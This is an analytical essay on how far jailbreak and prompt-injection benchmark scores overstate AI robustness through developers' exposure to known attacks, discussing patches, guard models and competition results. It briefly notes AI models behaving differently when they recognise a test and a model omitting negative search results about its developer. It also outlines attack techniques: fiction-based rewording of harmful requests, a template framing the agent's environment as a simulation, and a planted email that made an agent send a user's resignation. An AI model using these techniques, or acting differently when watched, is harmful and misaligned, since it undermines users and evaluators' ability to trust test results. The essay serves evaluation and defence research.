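A model could also learn too shallow a rule. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. They tested eight open-weight systems with plain harmful requests and with the same requests reworked as jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks. Those three may have learned to refuse prompts that look suspicious. Other possible explanations are that they failed to understand the reworked requests or that the automated judges made mistakes. A system that reacts to a prompt's form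 would resist new jailbreaks that look familiar but remain vulnerable to ones that look like ordinary conversation.

As for the fifth premise, large developers that sponsor the same competition may have almost equal exposure, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the earlier estimates for Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark. But a developer outside the competition could get only the public attacks, which make up 3.5% of the benchmark. Exposure is therefore more likely to distort comparisons between sponsors and outsiders than those among sponsors.

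In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found unequal access of this kind at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They then trained models with different proportions of this data, and raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in that ranking. Pleasing voters is also a different skill from resisting attacks. Still, the experiment shows how much a developer can gain from data that only resembles the test.

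### What counts as exposure

The formula divides attacks into exposed and new, but many attacks fall somewhere between the two.

The clearest case is an attack whose exact text the developer already has. A computer can easily find such matches. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by giving each attack a digital fingerprint, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so the method would miss a copy with one extra comma.

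A paraphrase should therefore count as exposure too, since a model that has learned to resist one wording will probably resist a close copy. To find near-copies, the same researchers converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and linked attacks whose lists were very similar. The largest family contained 63 texts, and a developer that held any one of them had, in effect, seen much of what the other 62 could test. Any estimate of exposure, however, depends on how similar the researchers required two attacks to be before linking them.

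Sharing a technique is a much weaker connection. Two role-play attacks, for example, might have different stories, goals and wording. If a shared technique were enough, almost every attack would count as exposed for every developer, because most techniques are public. Attacks that share only a technique are better treated as new. If training on one role-play attack helps a model resist a very different one, the model has become safer, and a lower attack success rate on new attacks should reflect that.

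A new attack text in a familiar scenario is harder to classify. Suppose a developer has seen attacks that try to make an email assistant hide an urgent message. The developer could teach the model never to hide urgent messages, which would defeat new texts with the same goal but leave other harmful actions possible. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that something similar may have helped models in their coding scenarios, where 2.51% of attempts worked, compared with 4.82% in scenarios with other tools. The coding conversations came from real transcripts and may have resembled the models' safety training. The coding tasks may also have been harder to attack.

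An evaluator can handle this case by dividing the attacks into more than two groups. Suppose a developer has seen half of a test's attacks, and 1% of those work. Another 30% are new texts in familiar scenarios, and 4% of those work. The remaining 20% have new texts and new scenarios, and 10% of those work. The measured rate is 0.5% + 1.2% + 2.0%, or 3.7%. An evaluator that tried to correct for exposure by writing new texts for the old scenarios would get 4%, which is less than half the rate for attacks in new scenarios.

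The last case is a new attack by a person whose earlier attacks the developer has studied. Even if both the text and the idea are new to the developer, the attack may reflect its writer's habits. In Gray Swan's competition, 50 contestants accounted for most of the activity, and a model might do better on their new attacks than on those of strangers. The success rate of "new attacks" may therefore depend on who writes them.

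### Training every model before the test

Another response is to give every model the same preparation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposed this for tests of ability. The paper distinguishes training on a test's questions, which everyone regards as cheating, from training on the kind of task the test contains, which it treats as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

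The researchers compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Among models initially trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The newer models' advantage disappeared after the researchers trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21 places, the most of any model.

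Memorised questions probably don't explain the original advantage. On two other tests, newer models did no better than older ones. When the researchers rewrote those tests in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models scored well above the older ones. Practice with the format was apparently enough to produce an advantage, which suggests that an evaluator can't prevent preparation just by hiding the exact text of its attacks.

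Later work supports the method for ability tests. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied it to 61 models and 24 tests. Shared training raised how often two tests agreed on which of two models was better from roughly 76% to roughly 88%. It also makes last-minute preparation less worthwhile. Using one family of models and one test, Chen and colleagues estimated that a developer could change the ranking with 18 extra training steps, but would need 384,668 after the evaluator had given every model 3,000 steps.

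To apply this to safety rankings, an evaluator would train every model on one collection of attacks and test it on related ones. In the earlier example, this would put B back above A. But the shared training would narrow the difference between them, so the evaluator would need a much larger test. The method would also work less well if one developer had attack data that the evaluator lacked. Commercial attack data is often private, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that private training data could be difficult to correct for.

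The choice of training material could decide the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on different sets of reasoning examples and found that its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model then trains on the test questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct. This method wouldn't be safe to use on attacks, because a model that usually obeyed a planted instruction would learn to obey it more often.

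Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The comparison suits ability tests better than safety tests, because the runners knew the altitude in advance, while an attacker can study a model's defences and then choose a different kind of attack.

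Customers also differ in what they need to know. Zhang and colleagues say their method measures a model's potential after further training, while ordinary testing shows how ready it is for use. Potential matters to a company that plans to adapt an open-weight model and train it against attacks itself. Someone choosing a finished chatbot needs to know how safe that version is, including any benefit from training its developer has already done.

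For closed models, the method would need the developer's cooperation, because an outsider can't change the model's parameters. Some developers sell a service for further training, but Zhang and colleagues note that others don't make this easy. Such a service might also leave the guard models and other filters unchanged, and those can decide a model's rank. An evaluator could instead send every developer the same practice attacks, allow a fixed time to use them, and test with different ones. Developers would then have more equal access to attacks, but they could still put in different amounts of effort, and the evaluator would have to trust each developer's account of what other attacks it had used. The original method is practical now for open-weight models, but most models at the top of safety rankings are closed.

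### Contamination, Goodhart's law and test recognition

Accidental contamination happens when test material ends up in training data unintentionally, for example because a program collected it from the web. A developer can look for the overlap and delete it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings.

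Deleting known attacks from training data would make the ranking more accurate but the model easier to attack. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberate training on a benchmark's data as manipulation of its ranking. That description fits an ability test whose questions have no use outside the test, but it fits attacks less well, because criminals may try the same attacks and the developer has good reason to prevent them.

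Goodhart's law is much broader than the exposure argument. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law suggests that safety scores will become less reliable, but not by how much or whether the order of the models will change. The exposure argument fails if training on old attacks protects equally well against new ones.

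Developers can also exploit a measure without seeing its contents. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best result can get a higher score by luck alone. This is also an example of Goodhart's law, but new attacks wouldn't prevent it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, even if its developer has never seen any of the attacks. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named the evaluation organisations Apollo and METR in its reasoning during one safety assessment. Exposure to the attacks normally makes a model look safer, but recognising a test can make it look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models may comply more readily with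 harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

It also matters why a model recognises a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a task looks like a test but also occurs in normal use, a model will probably be just as suspicious in normal use, so the test result can still be a fair guide. If the model is reacting to an obviously fake mailbox, its behaviour may change when it gets a real one.

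An evaluator can separate exposure to the attacks from recognition of the test by changing either the attacks or the test environment and keeping the other fixed. If a model does worse on new attacks of similar difficulty in the old environment, exposure is the more likely explanation. If it does worse on the old attacks in a realistic environment, recognition is more likely. The two can occur together, because a developer that trains on a vendor's scenarios may teach its model what that vendor's tests look like.

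## What labs do with a published attack

Whether training on old attacks protects a model against new ones depends partly on what the developer changes. A patch is any change to a model or its filters in response to a known attack. It can be as narrow as a banned phrase or as broad as a redesigned product. Broader patches usually take longer to build but leave attackers fewer ways around them.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared several of the narrower patches. The experiment's design is still useful, though the models defended, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, are long out of date. The researchers gave each defence a few successful jailbreaks from each of six strategies, such as hiding a request in an ordinary task or writing it in code. They then tested it on new jailbreaks using the same strategies and on variants not included in the examples, such as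 requests in a different code. They also counted refusals of harmless questions from WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT.

All the defences learned from generated jailbreaks as well as observed ones. A language model summarised the strategy behind each observed jailbreak and wrote similar ones for other harmful goals, making 1,000 attempts per strategy.

### Blocking a text pattern

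The narrowest patch is a filter that blocks prompts containing certain words or patterns. Suppose customers are getting the bakery's ginger biscuit recipe by asking for a play about an old baker. The bakery could block every prompt that contains "play", "baker" and "recipe". The filter could go live the same day, because nobody has to retrain a model. But a customer who asked for a song would get past it, and it would also block a teacher's request for a school play about a baker's recipe.

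In the experiment, a language model wrote the filters' patterns and revised them until they caught the known jailbreaks without blocking many harmless prompts. After one example of each strategy, the success rate of those strategies fell more than 15-fold. The filters did considerably worse on unseen variants, so a test that replayed familiar attacks would have overstated how well they worked.

### Updating a classifier from a few examples

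A classifier can compare a prompt with known attacks by meaning, so it has a better chance of catching a paraphrase. Peng and colleagues tried two quick ways to update one. The first converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and trains a simple statistical model to recognize which lists look like attacks. The second leaves the guard model unchanged but gives it the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt. A developer can add an attack to either system without retraining a language model.

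The second method performed better on unseen variants. A guard model can probably identify what several attacks have in common, while the statistical model only measures resemblance. Both can still miss an attack that looks unlike any of their examples.

Every patch in the experiment raised the refusal rate on harmless questions, by amounts the researchers considered acceptable. Attacks are rare, so even a small rise can mean that a patch blocks more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless prompts and 100 attacks a day. A patch that stops all the attacks but wrongly blocks another 0.1% of harmless prompts turns away 1,000 of them. That might be worthwhile if the attacks could help someone make a weapon, but not if they could only make the chatbot swear.

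### Fine-tuning on generated variants

The most effective defence in the experiment retrained the guard model on the observed and generated jailbreaks. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the known strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. The average success rate across both groups was 12% without the generated examples and about 1.3% with the full set.

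This defence also caused the smallest rise in refusals, but the rise might be larger in normal use. Peng and colleagues set the guard model's threshold to keep its original refusal rate and trained it on harmless questions from the same collection they used for testing.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

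The 99% figure covers the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants of it. The patch may also have prevented little harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker had other ways to find them. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but its explanation fits how it sets its classifiers, which block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak that unlocks only those requests helps an attacker very little.

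Developers sometimes loosen safeguards again because of the burden on users. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that false positives might rise in a different set of Fable 5 classifiers while the company adapted them to new threats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A safety score from July may therefore not describe the product a customer used in September.

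### Adversarial training on a family of attacks

A developer can also change the main model instead of the guard model around it. In adversarial training, the developer trains the main model on attacks that currently succeed so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company does this for the agent in its web browser.

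OpenAI trained another language model to attack the agent. The attacker drafts a text to plant, receives a simulation of the agent's response and private reasoning, and revises the draft several times. One email it wrote made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still work.

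This kind of patch needs a new version of the model, so it is slower than adding a filter, but it may teach the model a general rule against planted instructions. If the rule is too broad, the model may ignore instructions the user wants it to follow, such as the directions on a form it has been told to fill in. OpenAI had already sent the retrained agent to all Atlas users when it announced the update in December 2025, but published no figures for the improvement or for any loss of usefulness.

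OpenAI also says it can use outside attackers' techniques in the same process. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the company had done extensive red teaming and had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions. Related OpenAI research on Instruction Hierarchy aims to teach models which sources of instructions to trust. This is broader than training on one family of attacks because the rule depends on an instruction's source, not its wording.

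These statements are vaguer than Dziemian's, that developers receive Gray Swan's attacks to train defences.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The broadest patch limits the damage from attacks that still fool the model. If the browser agent has to ask before it sends an email, the user has a chance to notice the resignation letter. If the agent isn't logged in to the mailbox, it can't send the letter at all. OpenAI recommends both precautions to Atlas users. They also help against attacks nobody has thought of yet. But they make the agent slower or less useful, and a user who sees too many confirmation requests may stop reading them.

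Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an idea of how much safeguards around a model can help. Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 environments that it keeps out of training. Without safeguards, at least one attack worked on Claude Mythos 5 in 71 of them. Anthropic then switched on a mode that scans incoming material for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, and no attack worked in any environment. The same mode cut the number of environments where an attack worked on Claude Opus 4.8 from 81 to one.

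Dziemian and colleagues go further and recommend designing agents so that untrusted text can't influence which actions they take. This is probably the slowest patch, because it could mean rebuilding much of a product. It also may not improve the developer's rank. Gray Swan's competition tested models in its own scenarios and without the vendors' filters, so a developer would get no credit there for a confirmation screen in its own product.

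### The case for training on known attacks

People collect attacks so that developers can fix the weaknesses that the attacks exploit. Suppose a developer received 1,000 working attacks on its email agent and kept them out of training so that its score in a ranking stayed meaningful. If a criminal then used one to steal a customer's files, keeping the score meaningful would not excuse the developer's negligence.

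Known attacks are also the ones most people are likely to try, because copying an attack takes less skill than inventing one. Anthropic is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and widely known techniques score higher on it. Patching a known attack forces attackers to do new work. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which it doesn't expect anyone to eliminate, and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

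Software companies have long fixed published bugs in the same way, and nobody accuses a browser maker of cheating if its browser then does better in a security test. The test remains useful after a developer trains on the attacks, because customers should know if a model still falls for attacks that its developer received six months earlier.

### Telling a safer model from a better score

A patch has improved security, and not only a score, if it blocks new variants of the attack without making the model refuse too many harmless requests. The variants must be written after the patch, because the developer could have trained on earlier ones. Their writers should know about the patch, because real attackers notice when an attack stops working and look for a way around it.

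An evaluator can also run new variants of a published attack on the model from before the patch. Suppose a patch cuts the success rate of the known attacks from 40% to 1%. People then study the patch and write new variants, which work 40% of the time on the unpatched model and 30% on the patched one. The score on the known attacks has improved by 39 percentage points, but resistance to the new variants has improved by only 10.

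The Rapid Response experiment met part of this standard by including unseen variants and counting refusals, but the variants were part of the benchmark's design, and nobody wrote them to beat a finished patch. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how such a patch works may be able to design around it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they think rapid patching suits cases where a single failure does little harm.

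The published figure for Fable 5 covers only the original technique, although government researchers at CAISI also tested the new safeguards and considered them very strong. When Anthropic brought the model back, it announced a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit new bypasses. Those researchers know the classifier exists and can try to get round it. Their results would be good evidence about the patch if Anthropic published the number of failed as well as successful attempts.

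OpenAI's process comes closer to the standard, because its automated attacker keeps looking for weaknesses in each updated agent. The attacker can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. But it may miss attacks that a human would find. Without published success rates, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how well the patches hold.

### Why a shared weakness matters more

Transfer results from Gray Swan's 2026 competition suggest that a patch would do the most good against attacks that beat strong models. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues infer that these attacks exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks that beat only weak models often rely on simpler tricks.

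The sample is small, and contestants could try attacks on Opus that they had already seen work on other models, which would make the attacks look more transferable. But the template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios suggests that the models share a weakness. It presents the agent's environment as a simulation and the planted instructions as the simulation's controls. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time contestants discovered templates that worked widely.

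The template's 63 known texts are nearly identical, and if a developer blocks one, an attacker can change a few words and try again. Training the model not to believe claims on web pages about the model's own situation should be far more useful, because it should stop all 63 texts and many that nobody has written yet, including in scenarios that no test covers. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak as worse if the same technique works for many tasks, and by the same reasoning a fix for such a technique prevents more harm.

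One developer could block only the 63 texts while another taught its model the general rule, and a static test that replays those texts would score them equally. An evaluator could tell them apart by testing new texts written from the same template. Counting all the texts from that template as one weakness would also stop a developer from climbing the ranking by blocking dozens of near-copies.

The 44 attacks on Opus could also partly test other developers' patches. Gray Swan did not give them to OpenAI, for example. If OpenAI's next model had learned only to resist the texts OpenAI did receive, many of the 44 would probably still work, whereas most should fail if OpenAI had fixed the shared weakness. The test is only partial because the contestants wrote the attacks before the patch existed, and someone who had studied the patch might still break a model that passed.

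## How far scores on known attacks overstate resistance to new ones

An evaluator measures a generalisation gap by giving the same system two sets of attacks, one that its developer could have trained on and one that the developer couldn't have. The comparison works only if the two sets are about equally hard and test the same skill. Few published studies meet that condition, and some of the largest reported gaps turn out to be much smaller when examined closely.

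### Guard models on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. A guard had to block the harmful prompts and pass the harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones.

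Chance can't explain a drop of 57 points. If the 145 new prompts were a random sample, the standard error of the lower figure would be √(0.338 × 0.662 / 145), or about 4 points. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because the prompts fall into only nine categories, but it is still far smaller than the drop.

However, the public set has a much larger share of harmless prompts than the new one. By Young's totals, the public set has 500 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, while the new set has 10 and 135. A guard that passed everything would be right on 38.5% of the public set and 6.9% of the new one, a "gap" of almost 32 points. One of the ten guards, a community version of LlamaGuard, came close to this, blocking only 4.5% of harmful prompts.

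The last two columns show rough success rates for harmful prompts alone, calculated from the same totals, for the nine guards with separate public and new scores. The rates are ranges because the totals don't show how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each guard passed.

| Guard model | Public, all correct | New, all correct | Reported drop (points) | Public, harmful blocked | New, harmful blocked |
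|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
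| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop nearly disappears, and ShieldGemma-9B's shrinks from 28 points to at most 9. But Qwen3Guard still falls from about 90% to about a third, and WildGuard and the larger Granite guard also lose a lot. These three were the only guards that did well on the public set.

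It seems doubtful that the two guards with the smallest gaps would be better choices where new attacks are likely, although Young suggests they might be. LlamaGuard-3-1B got 36% of harmless prompts wrong, and a guard that blocks prompts fairly indiscriminately will do about as well on new attacks as on old ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let only 12.5% of harmful prompts through but got about half of them wrong, apparently because many of its answers contained no readable verdict. In 11.1% of cases it chatted with the user instead of classifying the prompt.

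The new prompts were probably harder too. Many present a harmful aim as a business or research question, and the ten guards together misclassified 96.8% of the business prompts. One printed example reads like an ordinary question about defences against social engineering, and a guard given only that question could reasonably let it through. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on which prompts to block, but they could have agreed on a standard too strict for a useful guard.

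Difficulty also varies widely within the public set. The guards misclassified between 8.9% and 27.8% of JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests in each category, but 56.9% of a collection of jailbreaks that people used in 2022 and 2023. Both collections were public, so the form of a prompt may matter more than whether developers could have seen it.

Harder prompts alone don't easily explain why the ranking changed, though. Qwen3Guard beat Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B on the public set but got 19 fewer of the 145 new prompts right. It may have relied more than Granite on patterns specific to the style of public prompts. Young accepts that the results can't show whether any guard had trained on the test prompts themselves.

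### A detector that fell from perfect to zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even bigger fall. Their company, Quickium Technology, makes GuardNet, a small detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections. They compared it with other detectors. One of these, protectai-v2, scored a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts but 0.000 on 200 others, which they take as evidence of memorisation.

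The second set tests a different task. Its 200 entries are JailbreakBench's plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. A prompt-injection detector such as protectai-v2 looks for text that tries to override a model's instructions, and a plain request for something harmful usually contains none. The detector's makers may have intended it to ignore such requests. The 50 prompts in the first set do include injections, but a language model wrote them, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced well-known attacks.

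The zero can't be right as reported either. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. Neves and colleagues say they report each detector's best F1 across all thresholds. That can't be lower than 0.67, because flagging all 200 prompts would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5. The zero must come from a threshold at which protectai-v2 flagged almost nothing.

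GuardNet's F1 score was 0.92 on the 50 prompts and 0.714 on the 200, and the second score is only slightly better than flagging everything. Part of the first score came from moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65, which raised F1 on the 50 prompts from 0.77 to 0.92. Picking a threshold on the test is, in a sense, training on it, and Neves and colleagues themselves warn against the practice.

They also cite a better-designed comparison, Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers on a collection left out of their training data. Ordinary testing, in which every collection contributes to both the training and test data, inflated scores by up to 8.4 points. That is still enough to change a ranking, but it is much smaller than a fall to zero.

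### Rewriting familiar requests

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) studied chat models instead of guards, starting with AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests that many safety researchers use. Most of these requests contain words such as "steal" that make their purpose obvious, and many are near-copies. Removing close duplicates cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207.

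They then had a language model rewrite each request in neutral terms and move it into an invented setting, such as a game, while keeping the harmful aim. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. On StrongREJECT, a third collection that they hadn't used to design the method, it rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

The order of the models also changed. On the original HarmBench requests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest attack success rates, at 0.5% each. After one rewrite, they had the highest, at 89% and 83%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 started at 8.5%, behind five other models, and ended tied with GLM 5.1 for the lowest rate, at 70.5%. With 200 requests, the gap between 89% and 70.5% is too large to be chance, but most of the models in between are too close to rank.

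Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models had mostly been refusing alarming words. But the rewritten requests also move into fiction, a familiar kind of jailbreak, so they test something that the originals don't. Even a model whose developer had never seen AdvBench would probably refuse an open request more often than a disguised one. Their main results change both the wording and the setting, and changing only the wording would reveal much more about what the models had learned.

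The judging adds some uncertainty because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, and it had to decide whether advice about an invented world would work in the real one. Even so, a judge would have to be wrong most of the time to turn a small rise into one of this size. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if developers decided they needed better safety data. The results are good evidence that a low score on openly harmful requests is a poor guide to the score on disguised ones, but weaker evidence that exposure caused the difference.

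### The rise and retirement of the Agent Red Teaming benchmark

Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a commercial attack set, from its spring 2025 contest, whose sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Gray Swan kept 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each of 22 models in each of 44 scenarios. The maximum under that rule was 4,840, so nearly every model had failed repeatedly in nearly every scenario.

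At first, a single attempt broke models in 20% to 60% of the benchmark's scenarios, and ten attempts broke most models in almost all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the contest. Gray Swan planned to run the benchmark as a private leaderboard, partly to stop developers from overfitting to known attacks, and to refresh it through later competitions.

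By November 2025, according to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, with rates of 0.6% on one try and 4.8% within a hundred, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its system card. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said its models had scored near the best possible for several releases and that it would move to a newer Gray Swan benchmark. It had stopped reporting the old one by July 24, about 15 months after the contest ended.

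The fall from 63% to 4.8% probably overstates the change. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic published one chart for indirect prompt injections and another that also included jailbreaks and other direct attacks. Success rates were higher throughout the second chart. The Decoder's figures probably come from that chart, while the later results appear to cover only indirect injections.

The Mythos Preview figures also show why the test had stopped being useful for comparing Claude models. If every try had an independent 0.6% chance of success, the success rate within a hundred tries would be 45%. The reported rate was 4.8%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in very few scenarios. Averaged over 19 scenarios, 4.8% is equivalent to less than one scenario in which the attack always succeeds, so whether the next model does better or worse could depend on one or two scenarios.

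The benchmark could still show differences between developers. In the same comparison of 14 models, attacks on the weakest Gemini model worked 75.6% of the time within a hundred tries. A customer choosing between companies could have kept using the benchmark for a while after it stopped being useful to Anthropic.

### Better models or familiar attacks

Training on related attacks probably explains some of the fall. Anthropic worked on prompt injection directly, and the Opus 4.5 system card describes a possible side effect. In two isolated tests, early versions of the model left out relevant information they had found, such as negative search results about Anthropic's own safety work. Anthropic thinks its measures against prompt injection were the most likely cause. If so, the training changed how the model treated the material it found in general, not just how it handled specific attack texts,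 and in these tests that wider change did some harm.

Old attacks can also become less effective against new models that weren't trained on them. In the 2025 contest, attacks worked best on the models that contestants had written them for. A later model may resist an attack because it differs from the original target, and someone could perhaps make the attack work again with small changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the old attacks still worked on Gemini models a year later. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that models from the same developer share weaknesses, so the attacks may have stayed effective longer on Gemini than on Claude.

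The best evidence of real improvement comes from new attacks. For Sonnet 5's release, Gray Swan ran a one-week contest with 11 new scenarios and hid the models' names. Only 0.19% of attack attempts succeeded against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% for the older Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. As in its July comparison, Anthropic switched off product safeguards only for the Claude models, so the setup doesn't seem to have favoured them. Memorising the old benchmark's texts wouldn't have helped much, since contestants could write new ones and change them as they went. Still, many contestants may have brought habits from earlier contests.

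In 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the strongest models within about a day, but Fredrikson told Kahn that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. In the 2026 contest, which measured effort in attempts rather than hours, attackers succeeded on average once every 530 or so attempts against Sonnet 5, once every 71 against Sonnet 4.6 and once every 32 against GPT-5.5. These averages include everyone's failed experiments, so an experienced attacker with a good idea could need far fewer attempts.

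A good score on a fixed set of attacks has been a poor guide to resistance against new ones in at least one setting. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The Opus 5 system card compares Mythos 5 with other Claude models on Gray Swan's newer benchmark and on attacks in 129 browser environments that Anthropic keeps out of training.

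| Model, with reasoning on | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 tries | Browser environments, success per try |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 has the worst score in the first column and the best in the second. Mythos 5 does well on the fixed benchmark even when attackers get 15 attempts, but nearly a third of single attempts against it succeed in a browser. The difference is large enough to mislead someone choosing a model for a browser agent.

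These results don't prove overfitting to known attacks. A browser agent faces different material from a coding agent, and professional red teamers wrote the browser attacks. Anthropic also selected the environments so that the model would always see the attack. All four models come from one developer, which had much the same attack data available for each, so exposure to that data doesn't readily explain why Sonnet 5 held up and Mythos 5 didn't. Sonnet 5 may have had more training on browser tasks.

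The results suggest that recent Claude models are harder to hijack than their predecessors, by roughly the sevenfold difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in the live contest. But a near-zero score on an old attack set doesn't show that the risk is near zero. It is not known how much of the decline in scores on the old benchmark came from exposure to its attacks.

### An experiment that would separate the two

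The earlier Rapid Response experiment came closest to an answer, because Peng and colleagues controlled which attacks each defence had seen. After they retrained the guard model, known strategies succeeded 0.4% as often as before, and unseen variants 6.4% as often. The retraining therefore helped against unseen variants too, but if both kinds of attack had started at the same success rate, a test on known strategies would have understated the remaining risk by a factor of 16.

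A vendor could run a similar experiment on a frontier model. After a competition, it would randomly split the successful attacks in half, send one half to a developer and withhold the other. Near-copies and attacks from the same template would have to stay in the same half, so that the developer doesn't receive attacks very similar to the withheld ones. The random split would make the halves about equally hard, a match that Young's comparison lacked.

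The vendor would then test the developer's old and new models on both the delivered and the withheld half. Suppose 20% of the attacks in each half work on the old model, while on the new model 1% of the delivered attacks and 8% of the withheld ones work. The 7-point difference is the effect of having seen those particular attacks. The fall from 20% to 8% on the withheld half reflects better general resistance, staleness or both.

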